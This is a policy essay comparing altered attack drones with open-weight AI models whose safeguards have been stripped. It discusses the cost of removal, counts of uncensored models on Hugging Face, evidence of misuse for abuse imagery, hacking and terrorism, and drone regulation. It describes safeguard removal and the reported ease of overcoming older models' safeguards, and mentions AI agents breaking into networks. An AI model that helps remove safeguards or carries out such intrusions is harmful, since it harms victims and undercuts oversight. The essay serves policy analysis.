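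Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, used the serial numbers of nine quadcopters to find the shops and websites that had sold them. In several cases someone had bought the drone in one country and activated it in another before fighters flew it in Iraq or Syria. Activating a DJI drone, for example, meant logging in to an account with the company, which created a record. An Indian website sold one quadcopter in August 2016, and it was apparently activated in Britain that November and turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards. The British location may be false, because the buyer could have disguised where he was connecting from.

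Investigators made arrests by following the network. In December 2015 a drone strike killed one brother in Syria, and within days police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates. American agents arrested a man in Maryland who had received more than $8,000 from the brothers to carry out an attack. In September 2017 Spanish police arrested the other brother, while police in Bangladesh detained 11 people and police in Denmark arrested a man accused of shipping drones.

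The bombing campaign peaked between these two rounds of arrests, so the first round didn't prevent it. By the time of the second, reported sightings of the group's drones had fallen to a handful a month. The purchases gave investigators people to arrest and sellers to question, but there is little sign that the arrests and questioning limited how many drones the group had.

Investigators would have fewer leads with a stripped model than with a drone. Nobody has to order it from a shop or send it through customs, and a copy has no serial number. If police found one on a suspect's laptop, they could compare the file with published versions and perhaps identify the account that uploaded it. But the same file might be on thousands of other computers, and nothing in it would show how the suspect got it. To find that out, police would have to rely on records from the laptop or the hosting platform.

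### What each extra copy costs

If a drone costs *p* and altering it costs *a*, then *n* altered drones cost *n*(*p* + *a*), so twice as many drones cost twice as much. Removing a model's safeguards costs a fixed sum, *F*, however many people use the result. Divided among *n* copies, that sum is *F*/*n* per copy, which shrinks as more people download the model. Each user's spending on running the model is extra.

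Russian volunteers claimed to have altered 250,000 drones with their "1001" firmware, one drone at a time. If each drone cost $500 and each alteration $10, both invented prices, the total would be $127.5 million. In 2023, researchers removed a model's safeguards for $200. If people downloaded such a model 250,000 times, the alteration would cost less than a tenth of a cent per copy.

Raising the one-time cost of removing a model's safeguards adds little to the cost per copy. Fasano and colleagues estimated that removal would cost an experienced team $1,200 for GLM-5.3, or about half a cent per copy. If better tamper resistance raised that to $1 million, each copy would still cost only $4. Making removal more expensive therefore helps only if it deters everyone who would otherwise pay the full cost and publish the result. A cost of $1 million would probably deter hobbyists but not a government.

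A quarter of a million downloads is realistic for a popular model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with over 19 million, was an ordinary model that never had refusal training, so the study's figures overstate the demand for models with their safeguards removed. Downloads also outnumber users, since one person or program can download the same file repeatedly.

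The comparison also treats a downloaded file as equivalent to a drone at the front. This overstates the importance of many downloads, because people often try a model once and forget about it. But a single copy can also answer any number of questions, without a drone's limitation of being in only one place at a time. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how many people could get a model without safeguards than to how much harm they would do.

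### Stripped models on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a report from 10a Labs, had already used a broader search and counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The two counts used different methods, so the lower July figure isn't evidence of a decline. The larger count also depends on an AI classifier whose decisions nobody checked by hand.

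Repackaging mostly means compressing a model so that it runs on ordinary computers. Each original had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, but one producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 copies. Without that producer, the average falls below two.

The people who strip safeguards from models are mostly different from those who repackage the stripped models. At least 1,055 accounts had published original stripped models, and 61 per cent of those accounts had published only one. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. The number of originals published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a program released in late 2025 automated much of the work.

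Garcia and colleagues conclude that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, since other accounts already have copies. They regard the repackagers as the bottleneck in the supply. One of the three largest repackagers has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. Garcia and colleagues state that the 936 copies it had made are still available elsewhere, but don't say how many. Other people could presumably take over the work, since much of it is automated.

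In early October, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same creator was still offering another stripped version and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other accounts were still advertising models for cyberattacks. The company didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed that model and left the others up.

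Its rules allow this inconsistency because they ban content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will help with hacking, but also with nearly everything else, so it is hard to say what it was designed for. The developer of one program for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". If a model is judged by its uploader's description, the uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander one.

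Hugging Face could act more widely without changing its rules. It can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which records the rules as of August 2026. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk of their models generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals seems to do the opposite, though ConductAtlas's label for this rule suggests it may cover only Australian users. Another clause lets the company moderate other kinds of content case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted on stripped models only after users reported them.

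Even consistent removal would leave copies elsewhere. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had spread to five other platforms. In 2025, Civitai, a platform for image-making models, deleted at least 50,000 that could imitate real people, and users then re-uploaded some of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The 5,000 in the headline are at most a tenth of those deleted. The others may have moved to places the reporters didn't check, but some may have become hard to find.

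That would help somewhat, because convenience seems to matter a great deal. Garcia and colleagues also counted new applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before the supply of models jumped, at about the time they became much easier to install. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that many developers use whatever is easiest to install. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering stripped models to everyone.

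### Drone software is copied too

A drone's software is also a file. The makers of the "1001" firmware tried to keep theirs private, but much other drone software is free for anyone to copy. Righetti and Boulanin point out that Ukrainian manufacturers now widely use an open-source flight-control program in attack drones. Such programs run the motors and keep the aircraft stable, and hobbyists use them for racing and filming.

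Anyone with programming knowledge can change these programs, and both armies in Ukraine have done so. The Russian side alone had at least 25 versions by early 2026. One group released updates every month or even every two weeks, apparently in response to reports from the front, and distributed them through a messaging app. Its mistakes spread the same way. One version prevented pilots from switching off the motors after starting them, and some people were injured.

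As with a stripped model, someone has to write an alteration to flight software only once, and each further copy is nearly free. Flight software is therefore a closer precedent than whole drones. It is not an encouraging one, since nobody seems able to stop an altered version from circulating. Righetti and Boulanin add that mature software is easier to misuse than a research paper because it takes less work to put to use. A stripped model compressed for a laptop is at the mature end of that scale.

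But flight software is useless without an aircraft, whereas anyone who downloads a small model probably already owns the computer to run it.

### The computers that large models need

An ordinary computer can't run the largest models at a useful speed, because it would have to hold their weights in memory. If each weight is compressed to half a byte, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,400 gigabytes, while a gaming graphics card usually has between 8 and 32.

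Most people can therefore run only the smaller stripped models. Garcia and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the entries they counted had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range best suited to consumer hardware. These models are much weaker than the ones that worried government testers in 2026. The hardware needed to run the most capable models can cost far more than a drone.

But users can share that hardware in a way that pilots can't share a drone, because one group of servers can answer thousands of people. Most users of a very large model will therefore go through an inference provider instead of buying their own machines. A provider has premises, a bank account and paying customers, and it can keep records of who used which model. Investigators could therefore approach it in much the same way as the shops that sold drones to the Islamic State's buyers.

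Identifying a provider helps only if the provider is willing to refuse customers or can be forced to. Garcia and colleagues describe one company that openly sells access to models with their safeguards removed alongside mainstream ones. It commissioned one of these altered models from a prolific producer and charges $0.20 to process a million tokens of users' text, or about 750,000 words. Other people then repackaged that model 73 times on Hugging Face, so the company no longer controls who can use it. A customer could also rent bare servers and install a model privately, and the rental company might then know the customer's identity without knowing what the servers were running.

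Running a large open-weight model on private machines is not suspicious in itself. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, which didn't work. Boudier urges companies to have an open-weight model running on their own machines before they need it. If companies follow that advice, it will be harder to tell a criminal's rented servers from a security team's.

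Any given level of ability will also need less hardware over time, because developers keep making small models more capable. An ability that requires a data centre in 2026 may be available on a good laptop a few years later.

### Recalls and updates

A drone maker can change a product after selling it. In 2017 DJI began requiring owners to log in and activate the latest firmware, which matched each drone to the rules of the country where it was flying. The company could add a no-fly zone in the same way, and pilots who wanted an update's other improvements had to accept the new limits too. Owners could avoid this, but many ordinary pilots presumably had no reason to bother.

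The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to downloaded copies. It can publish a new version with stronger safeguards, and honest users may switch because the new version is better in other ways. But the old version still works, and someone who wants a model without safeguards can ignore the new one.

Many lawful users like that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. Vonk, who often argues for running models at home, values that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Drone owners had similar worries about DJI, which altered their drones' limits after they had paid for them. A developer that could recall a dangerous model could also withdraw a useful one from a hospital or business that depended on it.

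Wear eventually takes some drones out of use, as a recall would. Batteries age and aircraft crash, so a group that loses its suppliers and workshops will have fewer drones within months. A model file doesn't wear out, though it can become less useful for some purposes. Software companies repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, and a hacker may need a newer model to find others. Information about explosives or dangerous biology doesn't go out of date in the same way, so a 2026 model with its safeguards removed could be just as useful to a bomb-maker ten years later.

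## Have altered models been misused as widely as altered drones?

People have misused altered image models on a large scale, mainly to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Misuse of altered text models is much less documented. Many reports describe hackers and terrorists using AI, but there is apparently no public count of how many used a model with its safeguards removed. Armed drone attacks are better documented, with more than a thousand reported in Mexico alone since 2020.

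Some of the reported misuse involves ordinary chatbots. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". A case like this is evidence that an AI product can play a part in a plot, but not that removing a model's safeguards would have made a difference.

### Sexual images of children and adults

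The evidence of misuse is strongest for sexual images of children. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. The research it cites for this is mostly from 2024 and 2025, and simpler tools have spread since.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, publishes the most detailed figures. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They found 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before, and put 65 per cent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. AI material was still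 a small share of all the material the analysts handled.

In October 2026 the IWF reported that it had found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate had nearly tripled. The new figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so they can't be compared with the 8,029.

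Many of the victims are real children. A service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down had already received 420 reports in 2026 of images the children believed were fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA.

These totals cover every kind of AI tool, including apps that need no technical skill, so they don't measure altered models alone. An image file sometimes contains information about the model that made it, but offenders can delete that. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* points out that the totals also depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. More thorough searching could explain some of the jump from 13 videos to 3,443, but probably not most of it. Many more open-source video models also became available in 2025.

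More direct evidence of altered models comes from a dark web forum, where IWF analysts found 202 models in December 2025. Some produced likenesses of known abuse victims, and others of child actors, influencers or young athletes. The files are small and run offline, so users can pass them on privately after a website has deleted them.

These models resemble armed drones more than drones with their geofencing disabled, because someone has trained them to produce something specific that the original did not. The offender adds a set of training pictures. If the pictures show abuse, possessing them is generally already a crime, so the law restricts them much as it restricts explosives. But photographs of a child actor are legal and easy to find, so someone who wants to imitate that child faces no obstacle comparable to a drone pilot's search for a grenade.

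Less is known about sexual images of adults. Bengio and colleagues say that AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent are well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is. The number of models available may be the best indication of scale. Civitai, for example, deleted at least 50,000 that imitated real people. Some of these may not have been intended for sexual images, and nobody knows how many images people made with them.

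Comparing the number of images with the number of drone attacks would be misleading, because one person can make a great many images in an evening, while every drone attack takes a flight. A few offenders could therefore account for much of the IWF's total. The rates of growth are a little easier to compare. Mexico's count of drone attacks rose about twentyfold in its first year of rapid growth, while the IWF's count of AI videos rose more than 260-fold, presumably in part because each new video doesn't require another aircraft and bomb.

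### Cyberattacks

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attackers using automated hacking software originally meant for security testing. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents, from outages to intruders gaining control of their systems.

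None of the weaknesses was new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC said the hacking software gave typical attackers no new capability but also described "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the uplift is in speed, cost and persistence. A skilled person could carry out each step of these attacks, but the software works faster, searches more thoroughly and can run continuously. Drones similarly gave Hamas a cheaper way to hit targets it could already reach.

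The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, though the incidents it reported suggest that many organisations had not followed it. The attacks are noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future hacking software might be stealthier.

Johnson and Martin don't report how many of the attackers used open models rather than resold access, or whether anyone had altered the models. Many attackers may not have needed to alter them. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the safeguards of the older open models hackers use are easy to overcome. CrowdStrike was then tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a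 flaw within 90 minutes. Johnson doesn't identify the model the agent used.

If Loui is right, releasing a model's weights can help attackers even when nobody removes its safeguards, because the developer can't cut off someone who runs the model privately. The attacks the NCSC described are therefore better evidence about open weights in general than about removing safeguards.

The NCSC's report also followed two more cautious assessments. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks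 later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The statements refer to slightly different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. But anyone who had taken the earlier ones as a sign that attackers weren't interested in AI would have had to change their mind within weeks.

### Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism tracks real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 its tracker contained more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate models stripped of their safeguards from ordinary chatbots, so the number of cases involving a stripped model is unknown and could be zero.

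The 70 deaths also can't be compared with the deaths from drone-dropped bombs in Mexico or Colombia, because a death can be linked to an AI tool that didn't help cause it. The attacker may have asked the tool for help and then killed people in a way that needed none. If researchers counted drone deaths this way, they would include everyone who died in the Christchurch mosque attacks, because the gunman had surveyed his targets with a drone.

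The terrorism researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that AI makes terrorists more efficient but doesn't transform what they can do. They accept that it speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but find much less evidence that it can radicalise people automatically or lead to new methods of attack. Chemical and biological weapons still take considerable skill, and even al-Qaeda, which invested heavily in them, never demonstrated a serious capability. In an earlier false alarm, President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

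Glazzard and colleagues base their expectations on the technologies that terrorists have chosen in the past. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA's bombs used a cheap Swiss timer sold to remind motorists when their parking was about to run out. There are two published lists of features thought to make such technologies attractive to terrorists. Cronin's includes being accessible, cheap, simple to use, concealable, effective, mature and customisable. Glazzard and colleagues sort the items on both lists into what a technology can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what it achieves. They acknowledge that nobody has tested either list against evidence.

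Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all of this reasoning but thinks it makes stripped models more worrying. Hadley argues that a powerful stripped model on private hardware is accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. It is also hard to detect, since there is no account or log, and no company can cut off access. If terrorists prefer tools with these qualities, they will probably want one.

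The reply is most persuasive on secrecy. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that fear of surveillance may be one reason terrorists have been slow to take up AI, and running a model privately removes much of that risk. The reply is less persuasive on cost, because the most powerful models are too large for an ordinary computer, and renting a server means that a company again has a record of the customer.

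Hadley's reply is also mainly about whether terrorists would want a stripped model. Glazzard and colleagues are more interested in what terrorists would gain from one. A technology can meet every condition for adoption and still not make attacks much deadlier. The Islamic State eagerly adopted consumer drones, but most of its drone attacks killed nobody.

The disagreement may arise partly because the writers have different people in mind. Glazzard and colleagues cite the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI, because they have no operational need for it. An organised group can ask its own bomb-makers and planners. Hadley is most concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves online and have nobody to ask. A model could correct their misunderstandings, help with a plan and respond as if the project were worthwhile, and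 these small contributions might add up over a long exchange.

Other researchers are somewhere between these positions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" result. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI makes the more likely scenarios only moderately worse, but warn that small efficiencies can compound. So there is fairly broad agreement that each gain is small. It is still unclear how much the gains add up to, and we can't determine that from a list of 30 cases.

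### Why there are no confirmed counts

Perhaps criminals rarely use stripped text models because ordinary ones are good enough. Models with their safeguards in place often gave real help in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Glazzard and colleagues cite a study in which plain requests for terrorist content succeeded almost as often as requests designed to get round the safeguards. If that is typical, AI misuse could be common while the use of stripped models stayed rare. But if developers made the safeguards more effective, more people would have a reason to remove them.

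Widespread misuse of altered models may also be delayed. Several years passed between the Islamic State's first bombing videos and the surge of drone attacks in Mexico. The delay for models should be shorter, because there is nothing to ship and little to build, and the attacks that the NCSC reported in November involved hacking software and models that were already easy to get. But the delay should be measured from when open models became useful for a given crime, not from when someone first removed a model's safeguards. Kimi K3, which can attack weakly defended networks on its own, came out only in July 2026, so a lack of cases from 2024 or 2025 is very weak evidence of what people will do with models of that kind. Court records lag further because, as Hadley notes, prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier.

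The third possibility is that the misuse is happening and nobody sees it. A drone attack has witnesses and often leaves wreckage, sometimes with a serial number, whereas a conversation with a privately run model leaves traces only on the computer that ran it. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model. Published cases therefore probably over-represent closed models.

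The pattern across the three kinds of harm fits this explanation. The evidence is strongest for abuse images, which analysts can find because offenders share them. In a cyberattack, the victim may see the intrusion but not the model behind it. In a terrorist plot, the conversation with the model may never be discovered. However, the same pattern would appear if stripped models were most useful for making images, which requires no explosives, laboratory or vulnerable network. The crimes that are easiest to detect are also the easiest to commit, so it is hard to tell whether the others are rare or hidden.

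Seized computers would be the best source of evidence. For each terrorism or hacking case, police could record whether they looked for a privately run model, whether they found one, whether its safeguards had been removed, and what the suspect asked it. Calculating a rate would require including the cases in which they looked and found nothing. If careful searches seldom turned up a stripped model, that would suggest such misuse is rare. If investigators found many as soon as they began to look, poor visibility would be a better explanation for the lack of known cases. If the share of cases involving stripped models rose steadily with the date of the offence, rather than the date of the arrest, that would suggest misuse had been delayed and the delay was ending.

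Even a careful search would need a fair number of cases. If a proportion *p* of offenders used a stripped model, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen cases would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 30 cases, about as many as the tracker contains, that chance is about 4 per cent if one offender in ten used a stripped model and 21 per cent if one in twenty did. Finding none in 30 cases would therefore be good evidence against widespread use, but occasional use would still be quite possible. The tracker's own cases wouldn't suit this test because they are not randomly chosen and include only those in which someone had already noticed the AI.

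Closed-model companies could provide a different kind of evidence by sharing what they know with investigators when they shut out a group of hackers. Investigators could then check whether the group's attacks stopped, slowed or carried on as before. If they carried on, the group had probably found another model, though investigators would still have to establish whether it was a model stripped of its safeguards or a competitor's model used through resold access.

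## What did governments do about armed drones, and what did it achieve?

Governments have banned armed drones, required consumer drones to transmit their identity, restricted some exports and bought equipment to bring drones down. No published evaluation appears to cover how these measures affected armed attacks. The available evidence suggests that rules written for drones mostly affected hobbyists and careless pilots. Explosives laws, ordinary police work and, in Iraq and Syria, air strikes hindered determined attackers more than these rules did.

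### Bans on arming a drone

In October 2018, two years after the ruling on the Connecticut teenager's drones, the U.S. Congress made it illegal to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. The ban, section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act, carries a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation. The FAA's public warning, *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019), defines a dangerous weapon as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. It mentions online videos of drones with guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers, so the agency evidently had hobbyists in mind.

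Section 363 has no exception for flights over one's own land, although it doesn't settle the judge's doubt about whether Congress can regulate every backyard. It covers flying an armed drone, but not building or owning one. A $25,000 fine should worry someone who makes videos for advertising income, but it adds almost nothing to the long prison sentence that someone planning to bomb a Pride parade already faces under other laws. There seems to be no published count of fines under the section.

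Mexican cartels have many armed drones but apparently don't use them to attack people in the United States. The US National Counterterrorism Center knew of no such attack and judged that the cartels would probably avoid anything that drew American law enforcement or endangered their cross-border business (NCTC, 2025). If so, they are deterred by American policing in general rather than by the fine for flying an armed drone. They may also have less reason to attack there, because most of their rivals are in Mexico.

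Mexico's own law is much harsher. The *Decreto por el que se reforman y adicionan diversas disposiciones*, published in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación, on 7 June 2024, created a prison sentence of 10 to 20 years for dropping explosives from a drone on people or property. The sentence can rise by half if the target belongs to the armed forces or the police. Anyone who watches officials with a camera drone to evade or attack them faces 3 to 10 years.

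The decree also punishes preparation. Importing, making, assembling, buying or adapting a drone to carry explosives, weapons or drugs is punishable by 5 to 10 years in prison, even if the drone never flies. Prosecutors can therefore act against a workshop before an attack, which the American ban doesn't allow. But they have to show what the drone was for, and an unaltered quadcopter bought for a crime looks the same as one bought for legal use.

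The law seems to have had little effect so far. Rodríguez (2026), in *México, sin tecnología para atacar narcodrones*, reported that the reforms were a "dead letter" and that nobody had applied the penalties. David Saucedo, a security consultant, told the newspaper that no institution followed up such cases, and that people could buy drones freely without any record of the sale. These claims come from experts rather than court statistics, so there may have been some prosecutions. But longer prison sentences do little if offenders don't expect to be arrested.

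The best available count of attacks can't show whether the law worked, because the published summary gives no yearly totals for the whole country. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises the count, which comes from a study by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre funded by the US government. The study is presumably the source of the Mexican press's figures of 221 incidents and 77 deaths for 2021 to 2025. It found that only 27 of those attacks killed anyone.

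Recorded drone attacks by one cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, fell from 20 in 2024 to 2 in 2025. This is weak evidence that a law passed in June 2024 worked, because 15 of the 20 attacks took place over three days in March, before the law existed. Without those three days, attacks fell from 5 to 2, which could easily be chance or a change in how many attacks the press reported.

State legislatures have continued to raise sentences. Oaxaca's legislature voted in October 2026 to make the use of a drone an aggravating factor in other crimes, according to ADN Sureste's *Aprueban diputados reforma al Código Penal para agravar penas* (2026). Hernández (2026) reported a month later, in *Aprueban iniciativa para endurecer penas contra el uso delictivo de drones*, that the State of Mexico's legislature had approved up to a third more prison time for people who use drones to spy on intended victims.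 Neither change addresses Saucedo's complaint about enforcement.

### Rules for the drone itself

The United States published its Remote ID rule in January 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/945 sets technical standards for drones on sale, and most new consumer drones have had to meet them since January 2024. Neither rule requires geofencing, although Paterson and Khalil list the European regulation among rules that do.

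| What the drone must do | US Remote ID rule | EU Regulation 2019/945 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit its identity and position | Yes | Yes |
| Transmit the pilot's position or the take-off point | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the pilot about restricted airspace | No | Yes |
| Refuse to enter restricted airspace | No | No |

Both rules exempt many drones under 250 grams. The European rule requires a warning system called geo-awareness, which must accept map data and alert the pilot when the drone may be about to cross an airspace limit. Functions that keep a drone out of an area are optional, but any such function must work safely and tell the pilot when it is blocking the drone. DJI could therefore replace its blocks with warnings in Europe without breaking the rule.

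Both sets of rules address tampering only with the identity signal. American makers must design Remote ID to be hard to tamper with, and a drone with the equipment built in must not take off if the equipment isn't working. The European regulation requires that users be unable to change most of the transmitted data. These requirements have limits. The "1001" firmware turned off the identity signal on DJI drones, and someone who builds a drone from parts can leave the transmitter out.

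Even an accurate Remote ID signal is useful only if someone reads it. *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (Stanley, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains that anyone nearby can pick up a drone's number with a phone, but only the authorities can find out who owns it. *Drones* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the state, local and tribal police agencies it contacted had little knowledge of Remote ID. The FAA had given them few resources for using it. By January 2026, according to GAO, the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's details. A study of Remote ID's effects in its early years would therefore partly reflect poor police training.

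Poor training is a less convincing explanation for failures at military bases. Paterson and Khalil report some 350 drone intrusions at about 100 American military installations in 2024, and say that investigators failed to identify the operators after weeks of work. Perhaps nobody was listening for a Remote ID signal at the right moment, or perhaps the drones weren't sending one. If they weren't, Remote ID failed to identify the pilots the authorities most wanted to find.

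Criminals might also transmit a false identity. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* predicts that they will copy the electronic signatures of licensed drones, break into government registries, or bribe and threaten the officials who run them. Criminals may not bother while they can fly with no signal at all, although a false signal could help them by sending the police to an innocent person's house.

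Remote ID works much better for dealing with someone who flies near an airport without knowing the rules. That person has probably left the signal on, is standing close to the transmitted position, and will usually stop when a police officer explains the problem.

### Controls on supply

Cartels can buy most of what they need for armed drones from ordinary shops. According to NCITE's *Webinar Recap* (2026), Austin Doctor said that drone buyers can use normal retail channels and face "relatively fewer limitations" than gun buyers. NCITE's researchers argue that detecting drones and shooting them down isn't enough. They want governments to look for weak points in the whole supply chain, including complete drones, parts such as motors and batteries, and add-ons such as altered firmware and release mechanisms.

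China makes most of the world's consumer drones, so its export rules could have more effect than any other country's. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drones and parts, including some engines, cameras and radio equipment. A year later it dropped a temporary restriction on some consumer drones and extended the licence requirement to other parts. It also banned the export of any civilian drone if the exporter knows, or should know, that the buyer will use it for terrorism or military purposes.

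That last rule depends on what the exporter knows. A company that sells a thousand quadcopters to a wholesaler may not know who will fly them, and a buyer who wants them for a war has a strong reason to lie. Even if the Russian volunteers behind "1001" altered only half as many DJI drones as they claimed, they obtained about 125,000, mostly while the controls were in force and DJI was refusing to sell to Russia. Some of those drones may already have been in the country, and armies have better access to middlemen than a cartel or a lone extremist does. But a smaller group needs far fewer drones. No published study seems to have tested whether the controls made drones harder for such groups to get.

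International guidance is less demanding. In 2019 the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an informal group of about 30 members, mostly national governments, published the Berlin Memorandum, which lists 26 good practices for countering terrorists' use of drones. The UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted guiding principles at the end of 2023. Both documents are non-binding and encourage governments to assess the threat, share information and work with the companies that make and sell drones.

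The number of extremist plots involving drones rose sharply in roughly the same years. This doesn't prove that the guidance failed, since police stopped many of the plots and there might have been more without the guidance. But a government could endorse every recommendation without acting on any of them, so the documents alone are poor evidence of what governments did.

The most drastic restriction on supply came in December 2025, when the US Federal Communications Commission added DJI to its "covered list" of equipment it considers a security risk, which keeps new models off the American market. Paterson and Khalil describe this as a ban on new DJI products, but Stanley points out that it covers all foreign-made drones. The restriction had little to do with weapons. Its supporters feared that Chinese drones could send data to China, and some also wanted to make room for American manufacturers.

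The ban could still make it harder to arm a drone if it makes drones scarce. Stanley reports that DJI had about 80 per cent of the American market, and that before the ban the American equivalent of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. But drones already on sale or in people's homes are still legal, and a plotter needs only one. The man who planned to blow up a power station in Nashville meant to use a homemade drone. The ban also doesn't apply in Mexico or Colombia, where most of the recent attacks happened. It may inconvenience American police and rescue services, many of which rely on DJI, more than it hinders attackers.

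### Russell's proposal

In 2022 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a more ambitious plan in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. Every maker of civilian drones would check its customers' identities, build in geofencing and add a hardware kill switch.

Russell was mainly worried about drones that choose and attack targets without a pilot. Commercial drones could already dodge obstacles and follow a particular person. He argued that once someone adapted that software for killing, nobody could stop the code from spreading, so the only plausible defence was to control the aircraft. He accepted that governments had no obvious way to stop people from making a few such weapons, which might raise the deaths in an attack from tens to hundreds. He feared swarms most, because one person could launch thousands of these drones without needing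 pilots, and he thought they could eventually kill millions.

The closest precedents he cited were rules on nuclear and chemical materials. American regulators, for example, limit how much uranium a person can own without trying to account for every gram. Similarly, he wanted intelligence services to look for people gathering drone parts in large quantities or building assembly lines.

No major government seems to have adopted any of the three measures for civilian drones in general. Customer checks are perhaps the closest to existing practice. Many drone owners have to register with aviation authorities, and DJI has required buyers to activate their drones through an account. But registration depends on the owner coming forward, and the account requirement didn't stop the Islamic State's suppliers. In Mexico, according to Saucedo, there is no record of who bought a drone.

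Geofencing has weakened since Russell wrote, because DJI has dropped its blocks and European law requires only warnings. There seems to have been no progress on kill switches, and it is unclear who should control them. If the maker could ground any drone remotely, a Chinese company could ground an American fire department's fleet, which is close to what supporters of the US ban feared. If the police held the control instead, a hacker could steal it and ground the fleet.

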